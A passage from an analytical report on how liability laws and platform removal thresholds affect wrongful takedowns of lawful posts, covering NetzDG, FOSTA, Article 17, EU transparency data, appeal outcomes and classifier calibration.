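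Andres and Slivko collected the tweets in May 2020, so they saw only those still online. Hateful tweets could have become rarer because Twitter deleted them or because people stopped writing them. Andres and Slivko favor the second explanation, partly because Twitter's reported removals under NetzDG did not rise until 2019. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which Twitter deleted only 3.5% of the hateful tweets that researchers reported and 2.1% of those they didn't report.

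Their other argument is weaker. They reason that if Twitter had been deleting the worst tweets, each user's highest score in a month should have fallen more than the user's median score. They found clearer falls in the median. But for severe toxicity, the estimated fall was larger in the highest score (2.1 points) than in the median (1.3 points), although the estimate for the highest score was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

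If people did censor themselves, some of what they held back was probably lawful. Perspective estimates how hateful a tweet sounds, not whether it is a crime, so the average score falls both when users stop posting criminal insults and when they hold back harsh but lawful attacks on immigration policy. Neither change is a false positive, because the platform removed nothing, but the second is still a loss of lawful speech.

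The study comes closest to checking for missing posts by counting tweets per user. Andres and Slivko found no significant change, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly six tweets a month to a rise of about five. Users in the sample posted an average of 13 tweets a month on these subjects, so the study could have missed a 40% drop.

### Online hate and attacks on refugees

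Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, avoided the Austrian problem by comparing groups of users within German Twitter. They collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee". After NetzDG, toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, relative to everyone else. It fell by 5% among AfD followers.

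The 19% figure is probably too high. Some people have high scores in a given period only because they were unusually angry at the time, and their scores will fall afterwards whatever the law does. The usual check, that the groups followed similar trends before the law, doesn't rule this out, because the researchers chose the toxic users by their average score over that same period. The 5% figure for AfD followers doesn't have this flaw. But the AfD first won seats in the national parliament in September 2017, just before the study's "after" period begins, and that could have changed how its followers wrote.

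Jiménez Durán and colleagues then compared anti-refugee violence across municipalities with different numbers of AfD Facebook followers per head, using records of 10,080 incidents, mostly damage to refugee housing. After NetzDG, incidents fell by about 1% more for each standard deviation of additional followers per head. Incidents did not fall more in places with many AfD voters, which makes a general change in far-right politics a less likely explanation.

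The effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one, perhaps because the law made attacks harder to organize online. However, the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. In a separate comparison with 21 other countries, they estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year in Germany.

Less hate speech and less violence are benefits of the law, and they might justify some wrongful removals, but they don't measure how many lawful posts a platform removed to achieve them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and unlawful. If a platform removes only 50 of those, the hateful share falls from 10% to 5.3%. If it also removes 50 lawful posts, the share falls to 5.6%. A study of the remaining posts would find almost the same improvement in both cases.

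Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to include any harm to free speech, which they consider harder to measure. As indirect evidence, they report that AfD followers posted more tweets about refugees after the law and that discussion of censorship did not rise strongly. The four covered platforms they studied also gained about 8% more users in Germany, relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same sites in other countries.

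Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán present the research in *Moderating Without Censuring* as showing that moderation can reduce hate without harming public debate. That goes beyond the evidence, since a debate can stay active while a platform deletes lawful contributions to it. Müller and Schwarz (2025) are more cautious in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*. They accept that removing posts may distort online speech and suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead.

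### FOSTA and the closing of whole categories

A platform that fears liability can close the part of its site where risky posts appear, rather than judge posts one at a time. Some American platforms did this in 2018.

In April 2018, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) created an exception to platforms' immunity under Section 230, allowing some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of at least five people or recklessly disregards the fact that its conduct contributes to sex trafficking.

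Craigslist closed its US personal ads in March 2018, within days of the Senate's vote for the bill. It told users that it couldn't take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. The section had carried many ads from people looking for dates or friends. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week, though under a new rule that also covered gun and drug sales.

Closing a category makes sense when software can't tell its lawful posts from its unlawful ones. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), justice department officials said that online ads rarely if ever indicate trafficking. An ad from a trafficking victim may look much like one from an adult working by choice.

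Suppose every ad in a section has a 0.5% chance of being unlawful, and the text doesn't help identify which ones are. If each lawful ad is worth $1 to the site, then under the earlier formula the site should keep the section when the expected penalty for an unlawful ad is below $199 and close it when the penalty is higher. Closing it removes 199 lawful ads for every unlawful one. Adjusting the removal threshold can't improve that ratio, because all the ads have the same score. The loss also wouldn't appear in later statistics on wrongful removals, because users could no longer post ads in that section.

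GAO found that by March 2021 the justice department had prosecuted the new crime only once, in June 2020. No court had awarded damages under the same part of the Act, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit GAO found. Officials said that the law was still new and that other criminal statutes worked well. A GAO director told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be too early to judge the law after three years, but confirmed that it had not led to a wave of prosecutions.

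Craigslist could not have known this in March 2018. Even if it had expected very few prosecutions, it could not have budgeted for its managers going to prison as it could for a fine. The example suggests that a severe penalty can change a platform's behavior before any court imposes it.

FOSTA's effect on the rest of the market is harder to determine because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, five days before FOSTA became law. GAO says the two events together led many operators to move their sites overseas, and that buyers and sellers scattered across other platforms. GAO also found that the moves overseas made it harder to gather evidence. Supporters had expected the law to help police pursue such sites, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). The New Republic blames FOSTA for pushing sex work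 ads to the margins, but the seizure of Backpage could have had the same effect. Craigslist's decision is better evidence about the law because it came before the seizure.

Surveys of sex workers have the same difficulty. For *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online on behalf of Hacking//Hustling, a group that campaigns for sex workers' rights. About 72% reported greater economic instability after the law and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and most could not have known which event had caused their problems. Some of the ads they lost were for illegal services, because prostitution is a crime in every state except Nevada. These surveys are evidence of harm to the sites' users, but they can't show how much lawful material the sites removed.

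### Article 17 and YouTube

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing sites such as YouTube directly liable for copyrighted works that users upload without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must show that it made its best efforts to get a license and to block works that rightsholders had identified. It must also remove reported works promptly and try to keep them from reappearing. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice accepted that these conditions effectively require automatic filters in many cases, but upheld the article because of its safeguards for lawful uploads.

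Germany's law implementing Article 17 of the EU copyright directive took effect on 1 August 2021. For *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, Brieske and Peukert saved the published copyright rules and help pages of eight platforms four times between July and November 2021. Nothing relevant changed at first. By November, YouTube had opened one of its matching tools to every user, and TikTok had a working form for rightsholders to request that their works be blocked in the EU. But no platform clearly offered uploaders a way to mark a video as lawful before a filter blocked it, although the German law required one.

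Brieske and Peukert point out that a platform can owe damages for filtering too little, but mainly risks an injunction for repeatedly blocking lawful uploads, and only a users' association can seek one. Their findings fit the idea that platforms respond first to the duty with the larger penalty. However, Brieske and Peukert studied what platforms published rather than testing the filters, and they had no comparison country.

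For *Mandate to overblock?* (2023), Dergacheva and Katzenbach checked in 2022 which of 83,676 videos from German and French channels in a 2019 dataset were still available. Because France changed its law in November 2021, nearly four months after Germany, more videos might have disappeared in Germany if Article 17 increased blocking.

YouTube gave a copyright complaint as the reason for only eight of the 6,311 missing videos. Dergacheva and Katzenbach argue that YouTube's labels hide most copyright removals. For example, when YouTube closes a channel after three copyright strikes, it labels the channel's videos as belonging to a deleted account. They therefore also counted missing videos with vague explanations in categories prone to copyright claims, such as music, film and gaming. Excluding videos that users had made private, they classed 64% of the missing videos in Germany as probably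 related to copyright, compared with 40% in France.

This is weak evidence of an effect. The study has no removal rates from before the law, so it can't show that the gap between the countries grew. A video could have disappeared at any time in three years, and for most of that period neither country had applied Article 17. Germany applied it less than four months earlier, which seems too short a time to explain such a large gap. German channels may also have had more music or gaming videos to lose. Dergacheva and Katzenbach call the German law the most plausible explanation, but say they cannot prove it caused the difference.

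They also found that YouTube channels became more concentrated in a few genres, especially in Germany. But the number of German channels labeled "action game" fell from 224 to 24 in their samples, while YouTube dropped several labels and added a new one for video game culture. Relabeling could therefore explain much of the apparent loss of variety.

The study also didn't check whether any of the missing videos were lawful, and newer data don't show this either. *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2024) reports that YouTube had submitted more than 946,000 decisions about intellectual property to the EU's public database by August 2024. The database opened in 2023, too late to provide a baseline from before Article 17.

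### Brazil's 2025 ruling

Brazil has since made a larger change. Under a 2014 law, platforms were generally liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held this rule partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful posts if it leaves them up after a private complaint. Courts will presume it is liable for unlawful paid advertisements and for posts spread by bot networks, even without a complaint. It can also be liable for a systemic failure to act against some of the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism.

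The court kept the old rule for defamation and other offenses against a person's honor, where a platform still becomes liable only by disobeying a court order. Complaints about these offenses therefore provide a natural comparison group. If liability after a private complaint causes over-removal, platforms should have begun to remove more lawful posts reported as, for example, fraudulent, but not more lawful posts reported as defamatory. No published study appears to have tested this yet. The test would be less informative if platforms handled both kinds of complaint the same way to save money.

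### Measuring false positives

None of these studies measured false positives. The NetzDG studies used tweets that were still online, and the YouTube study had only basic data about videos that were no longer available. The Future of Free Speech's review of deleted comments did assess legality but had no data from before NetzDG.

To measure a law's effect on wrongful removals, researchers would need to start saving posts before it takes effect, both in the country concerned and in a similar one. They would then need the platform to identify the posts it had removed, and lawyers to judge whether samples of those posts from each period were lawful, without knowing which country or period a post came from. They would also need a count of the posts that software blocked before anyone could see them, which only the platform can supply.

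## Error rates and appeals in deployed moderation systems

Platforms hold most of the data needed to measure wrongful removals, and they publish some of it. The most informative figures come from cases where a platform changed the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts. No platform gave liability as its reason, so these cases show the effects of changing the threshold but not how often liability rules lead platforms to change it.

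### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to check, and every quarter the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that broke no rule. When the pandemic sent reviewers home in spring 2020, YouTube let the software remove videos by itself, accepting that it would remove more harmless videos. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, and miss more harmful videos, as the company explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

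The table's YouTube figures for late 2019 come from Tubefilter (2020). The later ones come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | October to December 2019 | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
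| Removals that users appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |

Removals rose by 87% in the spring, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. If appeals and reinstatements would otherwise have stayed at first-quarter levels, the change produced 159,000 extra appeals and 120,000 extra reinstatements, a success rate of about 75%. A lower removal threshold should have this effect because the extra posts it removes are those the software classifies with the least confidence.

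The overall error rate is very uncertain. YouTube reinstated only 1.4% of the videos it removed that spring, but if the removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about half of all removals were mistakes. The true rate is probably between those figures. Users also had less reason than usual to appeal, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed.

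YouTube also lowered its threshold for removing videos at the same time as it dropped human review, so the effect of the threshold alone is unknown. It did not say how many of the 661,000 additional videos removed for extremism were actually extremist.

Neal Mohan, then YouTube's head of products, told the Financial Times that the company had decided to "err on the side of making sure that our users were protected" (Tubefilter, 2020). Worry about regulators or advertisers may have contributed to the decision, but that is an inference. No new law that spring had raised the penalty for leaving videos up.

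Appeal counts also depend on whether a platform offers appeals. EFF pointed out that Instagram recorded no appeals in the same quarter, and Facebook very few, because Meta was warning users that it might not consider their appeals. Instagram's count of zero therefore does not show that it made no mistakes.

### Meta's thresholds in the Middle East

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta's managers made the automatic filters stricter for the region, and later stricter still for the Palestinian territories alone, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, Wall Street Journal, 2023). According to the Middle East Institute, Meta normally required 80% certainty before its software removed an inflammatory comment. It lowered that threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt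 and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

The earlier formula shows how large this change was, if the scores were well calibrated. An 80% threshold suits a company that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed comment. A 25% threshold suits one that considers a missed comment three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson said the threshold was lower for the Palestinian territories because more comments from there broke the rules. That reason is incomplete, because software will remove more comments when more of them break the rules, even if the threshold stays the same. A lower threshold would make sense if each missed comment had become more harmful, if the software scored hostile comments in Arabic too low, or if Meta wanted to keep the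 total amount of hostile material below some limit. Meta may have had any of these reasons in mind.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) confirms part of the story. Meta told the Board that it had lowered its threshold for graphic violence on posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, to prioritize safety. It had not restored the old level by 11 December. The Board adds in a summary of its decisions that Meta lowered its thresholds for hate speech, incitement, and bullying. The Board gives no percentages, so those come only from the press reports.

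The Board's case concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, without human review either time. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But Meta said it had rejected the appeal because its software showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the software might have removed it under the old threshold too. The larger problem may have been that the software did not appear able to apply warning screens to graphic videos shared to raise awareness, even though Meta's policy allowed such videos behind a warning screen. Software with that limitation will remove lawful war footage at almost any threshold.

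Neither Meta nor the Board published a count of wrongful removals before and after the change, so its effect on errors is unknown. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented a pattern of Meta suppressing peaceful posts in support of Palestinians. It blamed flawed policies, heavy reliance on automation, and government influence. Government influence comes closest to legal pressure, but a government can influence a company without threatening it with liability. Human Rights Watch also did not separate the effect of the lower thresholds from the other causes.

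### Meta's move toward higher confidence

In January 2025 Meta raised its thresholds for automated removal. Mark Zuckerberg announced that its filters would concentrate on illegal and very harmful posts and would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. For milder violations, the company would wait for somebody to report a post. He called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

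In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It had turned off some of its least accurate systems, raised thresholds and in some cases required several layers of review. By August, it put the reduction at more than 75% in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

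Part of the reduction may reflect fewer removals, since Meta removed less under many of its policies. Its global precision figures are a better guide to accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the share of removals that were wrong as about 10% on Facebook and up to 13% on Instagram. By June 2026, the shares were about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram. This is a modest improvement on the rough estimate of 10% to 20% for December 2024.

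The absolute number of errors is still large. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted about 36.5 million wrongful actions on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, a combined total of about 570,000 a day.

It is harder to tell whether Meta also caught "less bad stuff." Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts, and reported little change after January 2025 for most kinds of violation. The main exception is violent and graphic material on Facebook.

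| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
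| April to June 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributes a small part of the increase to its more cautious enforcement, but the published figures can't be used to check this because the labeling changed. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell in early 2026, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, after Meta began using large language models to find posts that its older systems had missed. This fits the earlier point that a better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other.

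SMEX (2025), a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, also objects to the prevalence figures because Meta changed some of its rules, including those on hate speech, at the same time as its thresholds. Once a rule permits an insult, leaving it up no longer counts as a miss, so reported prevalence can stay flat while users see more insults.

Meta said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. The announcement came less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so a political motive is plausible, though Meta's reports don't mention one. US liability law had not changed, which shows that a platform can raise its thresholds across a whole country without new legal protection. YouTube likewise lowered its thresholds without a new legal threat.

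Meta kept its automatic filters for illegal posts and relaxed them for posts that were merely unpleasant. That one detail does fit the liability explanation, but a company that cared only about preventing serious harm would have made much the same choice.

### Terrorism and child exploitation

If liability strongly affects removal thresholds, wrongful removals should be especially common where the law is harshest. There is some evidence of this for terrorism and child exploitation, but it has other possible explanations.

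In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal company documents. Politico reported from them that Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This most likely means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted as terrorist content had been misclassified, which would be a precision of 23%. It can hardly mean that the software deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

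If the software was well calibrated, a precision of 23% would mean that its removal threshold was below 23%, because every post it removed had a probability of being terrorist content above that threshold. That would be strong evidence of extreme caution about terrorism. But if the software was bad at classifying Arabic posts, its scores could have been far too high, and the threshold could have had any value.

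Other leaked documents suggest that Facebook's Arabic moderation software was bad. According to one, quoted in an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), Facebook was "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic". During the 2021 war in Gaza, Instagram briefly banned a hashtag about the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, and the company apologized for confusing the mosque with a terrorist group. Raising a threshold would not correct that kind of confusion. Arab News' version of the story, *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, adds that the company found it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed.

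Facebook modeled its list of dangerous people and organizations on the US government's list, which is one documented way the law shaped its rules on terrorism. Facebook could remove posts that criticized, satirized or even just mentioned a listed group. A company worried about helping a banned organization would have reason to write such a broad rule. The documents show how the list originated, but not that fear of prosecution determined how readily the software deleted posts.

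The same uncertainty applies to account bans for child exploitation. In 2025 BBC News reported that Meta had banned Instagram users for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, then restored some of the accounts after journalists asked about them. The banned users lost photographs, contacts and sometimes a business, and were accused of one of the worst crimes there is.

The legal risk is severe because knowingly possessing such images is a federal crime in the United States, and platforms must report the ones they find. A wrongful ban, by contrast, loses Meta one user. Under the earlier formula, a company in that position would set its threshold close to zero.

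People who accept a low threshold for removing suspected images of child abuse might still want a much higher one for permanently banning the person who posted them, because a mistaken ban does much more harm than a mistaken removal. A platform that uses the same threshold for both decisions will either leave up too many images or ban too many innocent people.

No public figures show how many of these bans were wrong, so nobody can say whether mistakes were more common here than elsewhere. According to its integrity reports, Meta sent the US clearinghouse for child exploitation over 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth, but those totals don't show how many were mistaken. Users would make the same complaints whether the wrongful bans came from a faulty new classifier or from fear of the law. In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board agreed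 for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts.

### Error rates in the EU's first harmonized reports

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports to use a common template appeared in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the eight largest social media platforms.

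The last column of this table is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the reports. It gives the share of tested items that must have broken the rules for those three figures to be consistent.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
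| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No share fits |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

These systems look very accurate when judged by precision alone. Between 0.2% and 6% of removals were wrong on most platforms, though about 14% of removals of user content on YouTube were wrong.

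Facebook's recall of 52% and TikTok's of 94% are not comparable, because the platforms evidently tested their software on different material. About 96% of the items in TikTok's test must have broken the rules, so they can't be a sample of everything people post. They may be posts that the company had already flagged. High recall on such a sample shows that the software agrees with earlier decisions, but it is little evidence of how the software handles posts that nobody flagged. Facebook seems to have attempted the harder measurement.

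Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all describe one set of posts, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged its results over countries or types of content.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is also hard to believe as a measure of the whole system. The company reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content in the EU in those six months. If those were 0.15% of what broke the rules, about 17 billion items would have broken them, even after allowing for wrongful removals. YouTube was probably measuring something narrower.

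Facebook's figures are the most useful for the liability question. For every 100 items that broke its rules, its software caught 52, missed 48, and wrongly removed about two permitted items. A company that feared missed posts much more than wrongful removals would probably lower its threshold for removal until it wrongly removed far more than that. But most of Facebook's rules cover material that the law allows, and the expected legal penalty for missing such material is close to zero.

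Trujillo and colleagues found many faults in the reports. Platforms had to break down these figures by the EU's 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country instead, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only seven languages.

The reports also don't match the EU's public database, to which platforms must send a record of each decision. YouTube's report lists the 30 million actions it took on its own initiative, while the database holds about 170,000. Snapchat's numbers are 19.8 million and 690,000. X reported 20.9 million such actions, but the database has no record of them. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled none of their database records as fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because the decisions came on the day of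 the post.

These faults also affect the earlier finding that platforms attribute about 99% of their decisions to their own terms. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of 2025. Some of the content in those decisions was also illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when a post breaks both the law and their own rules, they report it under their own rules. Only Snapchat systematically recorded the overlap, and it marked 28.9% of the decisions it made under its own rules as also involving illegal content.

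### What a reversal rate can show

Platforms reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures in the Act's first two years. These reversals are unusually clear evidence that platforms make mistakes on a huge scale, because the platforms themselves undid the decisions. The 30% reversal rate is much less informative, because very different numbers of mistakes can produce the same rate.

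Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly. Users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the correct ones, so the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 51% of the removals that users appealed.

Now suppose 20% of the removals are wrong, but the appeal form is hard to find, so only one in twenty of the wrongly treated users appeals. If 1.2% of the users whose content was correctly removed also appeal, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 9,600 unjustified ones. It again reverses 51% of appeals, although it made four times as many mistakes. To tell the two platforms apart, somebody would have to check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed.

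Platforms also decide some appeals wrongly. In the Al-Shifa case, software removed a post and then rejected the user's appeal. If the user had stopped there, the removal would have counted as correct. Such errors make the reversal rate understate how often removals are wrong, though it can also overstate this when a platform restores posts to placate users.

### Disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe

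The Digital Services Act lets users who lose an appeal to a platform take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and decided more than 10,000 of them. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) separates two kinds of decision that are easy to confuse.

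The Centre never saw the content in 72% of its decisions. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default. A default decision shows that the platform failed to cooperate, but not whether it moderated the post correctly. Platforms lost 88% of the time if default decisions are counted together with decisions on the merits.

Defaults were most common for account suspensions. The Centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 Facebook and Instagram cases. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension.

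When the Centre could see the content, it overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. The table shows the results for some of the policies it reviewed.

| Policy | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Decisions to leave up reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | 1,433 | 70% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | 18 | 61% |
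| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | 183 | 75% |
| Fraud and scams | 33 | 58% | 45 | 80% |
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% | 19 | 0% |
| All policies | 591 | 52% | 2,160 | 63% |

Many of the disputes over posts left up came from organizations that search for hate speech and choose which examples to submit, so the higher rate in those disputes doesn't mean that platforms wrongly leave posts up more often than they wrongly remove them. Three such groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time, compared with a little under 60% in the remaining cases. People who dispute the removal of their own posts are probably less selective and less expert.

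The Centre could also check a post that was still online by following a link, but it relied on the platform to supply a copy of a removed post. About two thirds of the removal disputes ended in a default, compared with about a third of the others. The 52% figure is too low if platforms tended to withhold the posts they had been wrong to remove, but not if posts went missing at random.

Even so, liability alone doesn't easily explain these results. The Centre found that more than 1,000 of the reported posts in these disputes broke the platforms' own rules and were still up. Hate speech is a crime in many EU countries, so platforms that deleted whatever might get them into trouble would have removed nearly all of the posts. The Centre also found that platforms had wrongly removed 35 of the 77 posts they had taken down as hate speech, and a platform can't correct both kinds of mistake by changing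 its threshold for removing posts.

Decisions about restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, come closer to the prediction. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals and none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. A very low threshold for removal would produce this pattern, although 19 cases are too few to establish it.

The Centre's decisions are not binding, and platforms also ignored most of its findings about posts they had left up. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram, much of it comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the posts stayed online. Meta would have lost almost nothing by deleting them, so it can't have thought keeping them carried much legal risk.

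The Centre decides whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, and a report that a comment breaks those rules is not necessarily a legal notice that the comment is criminal. The Centre does not accept disputes about copyright, child abuse material or whether content is illegal, so its figures leave out the areas where liability is most likely to make platforms remove too much.

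## What well-calibrated removal decisions would look like

To make good removal decisions, a platform needs scores that match how often posts break the law, thresholds that reflect the harm to everyone affected, and a different response to posts it is unsure about.

Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee the others. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, the scores were perfectly calibrated, but the platform removed 27,600 lawful posts because an expected penalty of $19 had lowered its threshold to 5%. A fair threshold also does little good if only half of the posts scored at 90% are unlawful. And if a post has a 60% chance of being unlawful, both removing it and leaving it up carry a high risk of error, even with an accurate score and a fair threshold.

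### Measuring and repairing calibration

To check calibration, a platform groups posts by score and asks people to judge a sample from each group. A reliability diagram plots the share of each group's posts that broke the rule against the group's score. Accurate scores produce points along the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the score and the observed share, weighted by the number of posts at each score. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts score 90%, but only 600 of them break the rule. The other 9,000 score 5%, and 450 of them break it. The gap is 30 points for the first group and zero for the second, so the calibration error is only 3 points, even though 40% of the high-scoring posts, which the platform would remove, are permitted. Platforms should therefore measure calibration near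 the removal threshold as well as overall.

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found much larger errors in a cheap commercial model. The study compared the model's scores for 142,658 online comments with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic. When the model scored a comment at 97%, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. A raw score of 50% corresponded to a corrected score of about 24%, so a platform that removed every comment with a raw score above 50% would really be using a threshold of about 24%.

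Platforms can often correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a number, the temperature, which the platform fits to examples with known answers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. The best temperature for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was 9, which lowers a score of 95% to 58%. Temperature scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

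This method never moves a score across 50% or changes the order of the posts. A platform with a 50% threshold would make the same decisions, while one with a 90% threshold would remove far fewer posts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) lists two other common repairs. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. On a random sample of comments, isotonic regression cut the calibration error of Yadav's model from 33 points to a still large 13.

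Recalibrating a classifier can't give it information it lacks. A classifier that gave every post in the earlier example a score of 13.6% would be perfectly calibrated, because 13,600 of the 100,000 posts are unlawful, but it would be useless for deciding which posts to remove. The best-calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked missed 54% of harmful items.

Calibration can also fail when a platform changes its software. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding a retrieval step to one model raised the share of posts it classed as offensive from 34.3% to 74.3% on one dataset, with the threshold at 0.5 both times. A platform that keeps the same threshold through an update may therefore end up applying a very different removal policy.

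### Calibration within languages, dialects and topics

Scores can be accurate on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 posts a 70% chance of breaking a rule, and 700 do. Half of the posts are in a dialect whose friendly teasing the software mistakes for abuse. Only 250 of those 500 posts break the rule, compared with 450 of the other 500. If the platform removes every post that scores above 60%, it removes all 1,000, wrongly removing 250 posts in the dialect and 50 others. Correct scores would have been 50% for posts in the dialect and 90% for the rest, and the platform would have left the posts in the dialect up.

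The remedy is to correct the scores separately for each group, which requires labeled examples from each, and small languages have the fewest. For dialects, the platform would also have to guess which one each user speaks, which many users might reasonably resent. Even with corrected scores, a group whose lawful posts often resemble unlawful ones would have more of them removed than other groups would.

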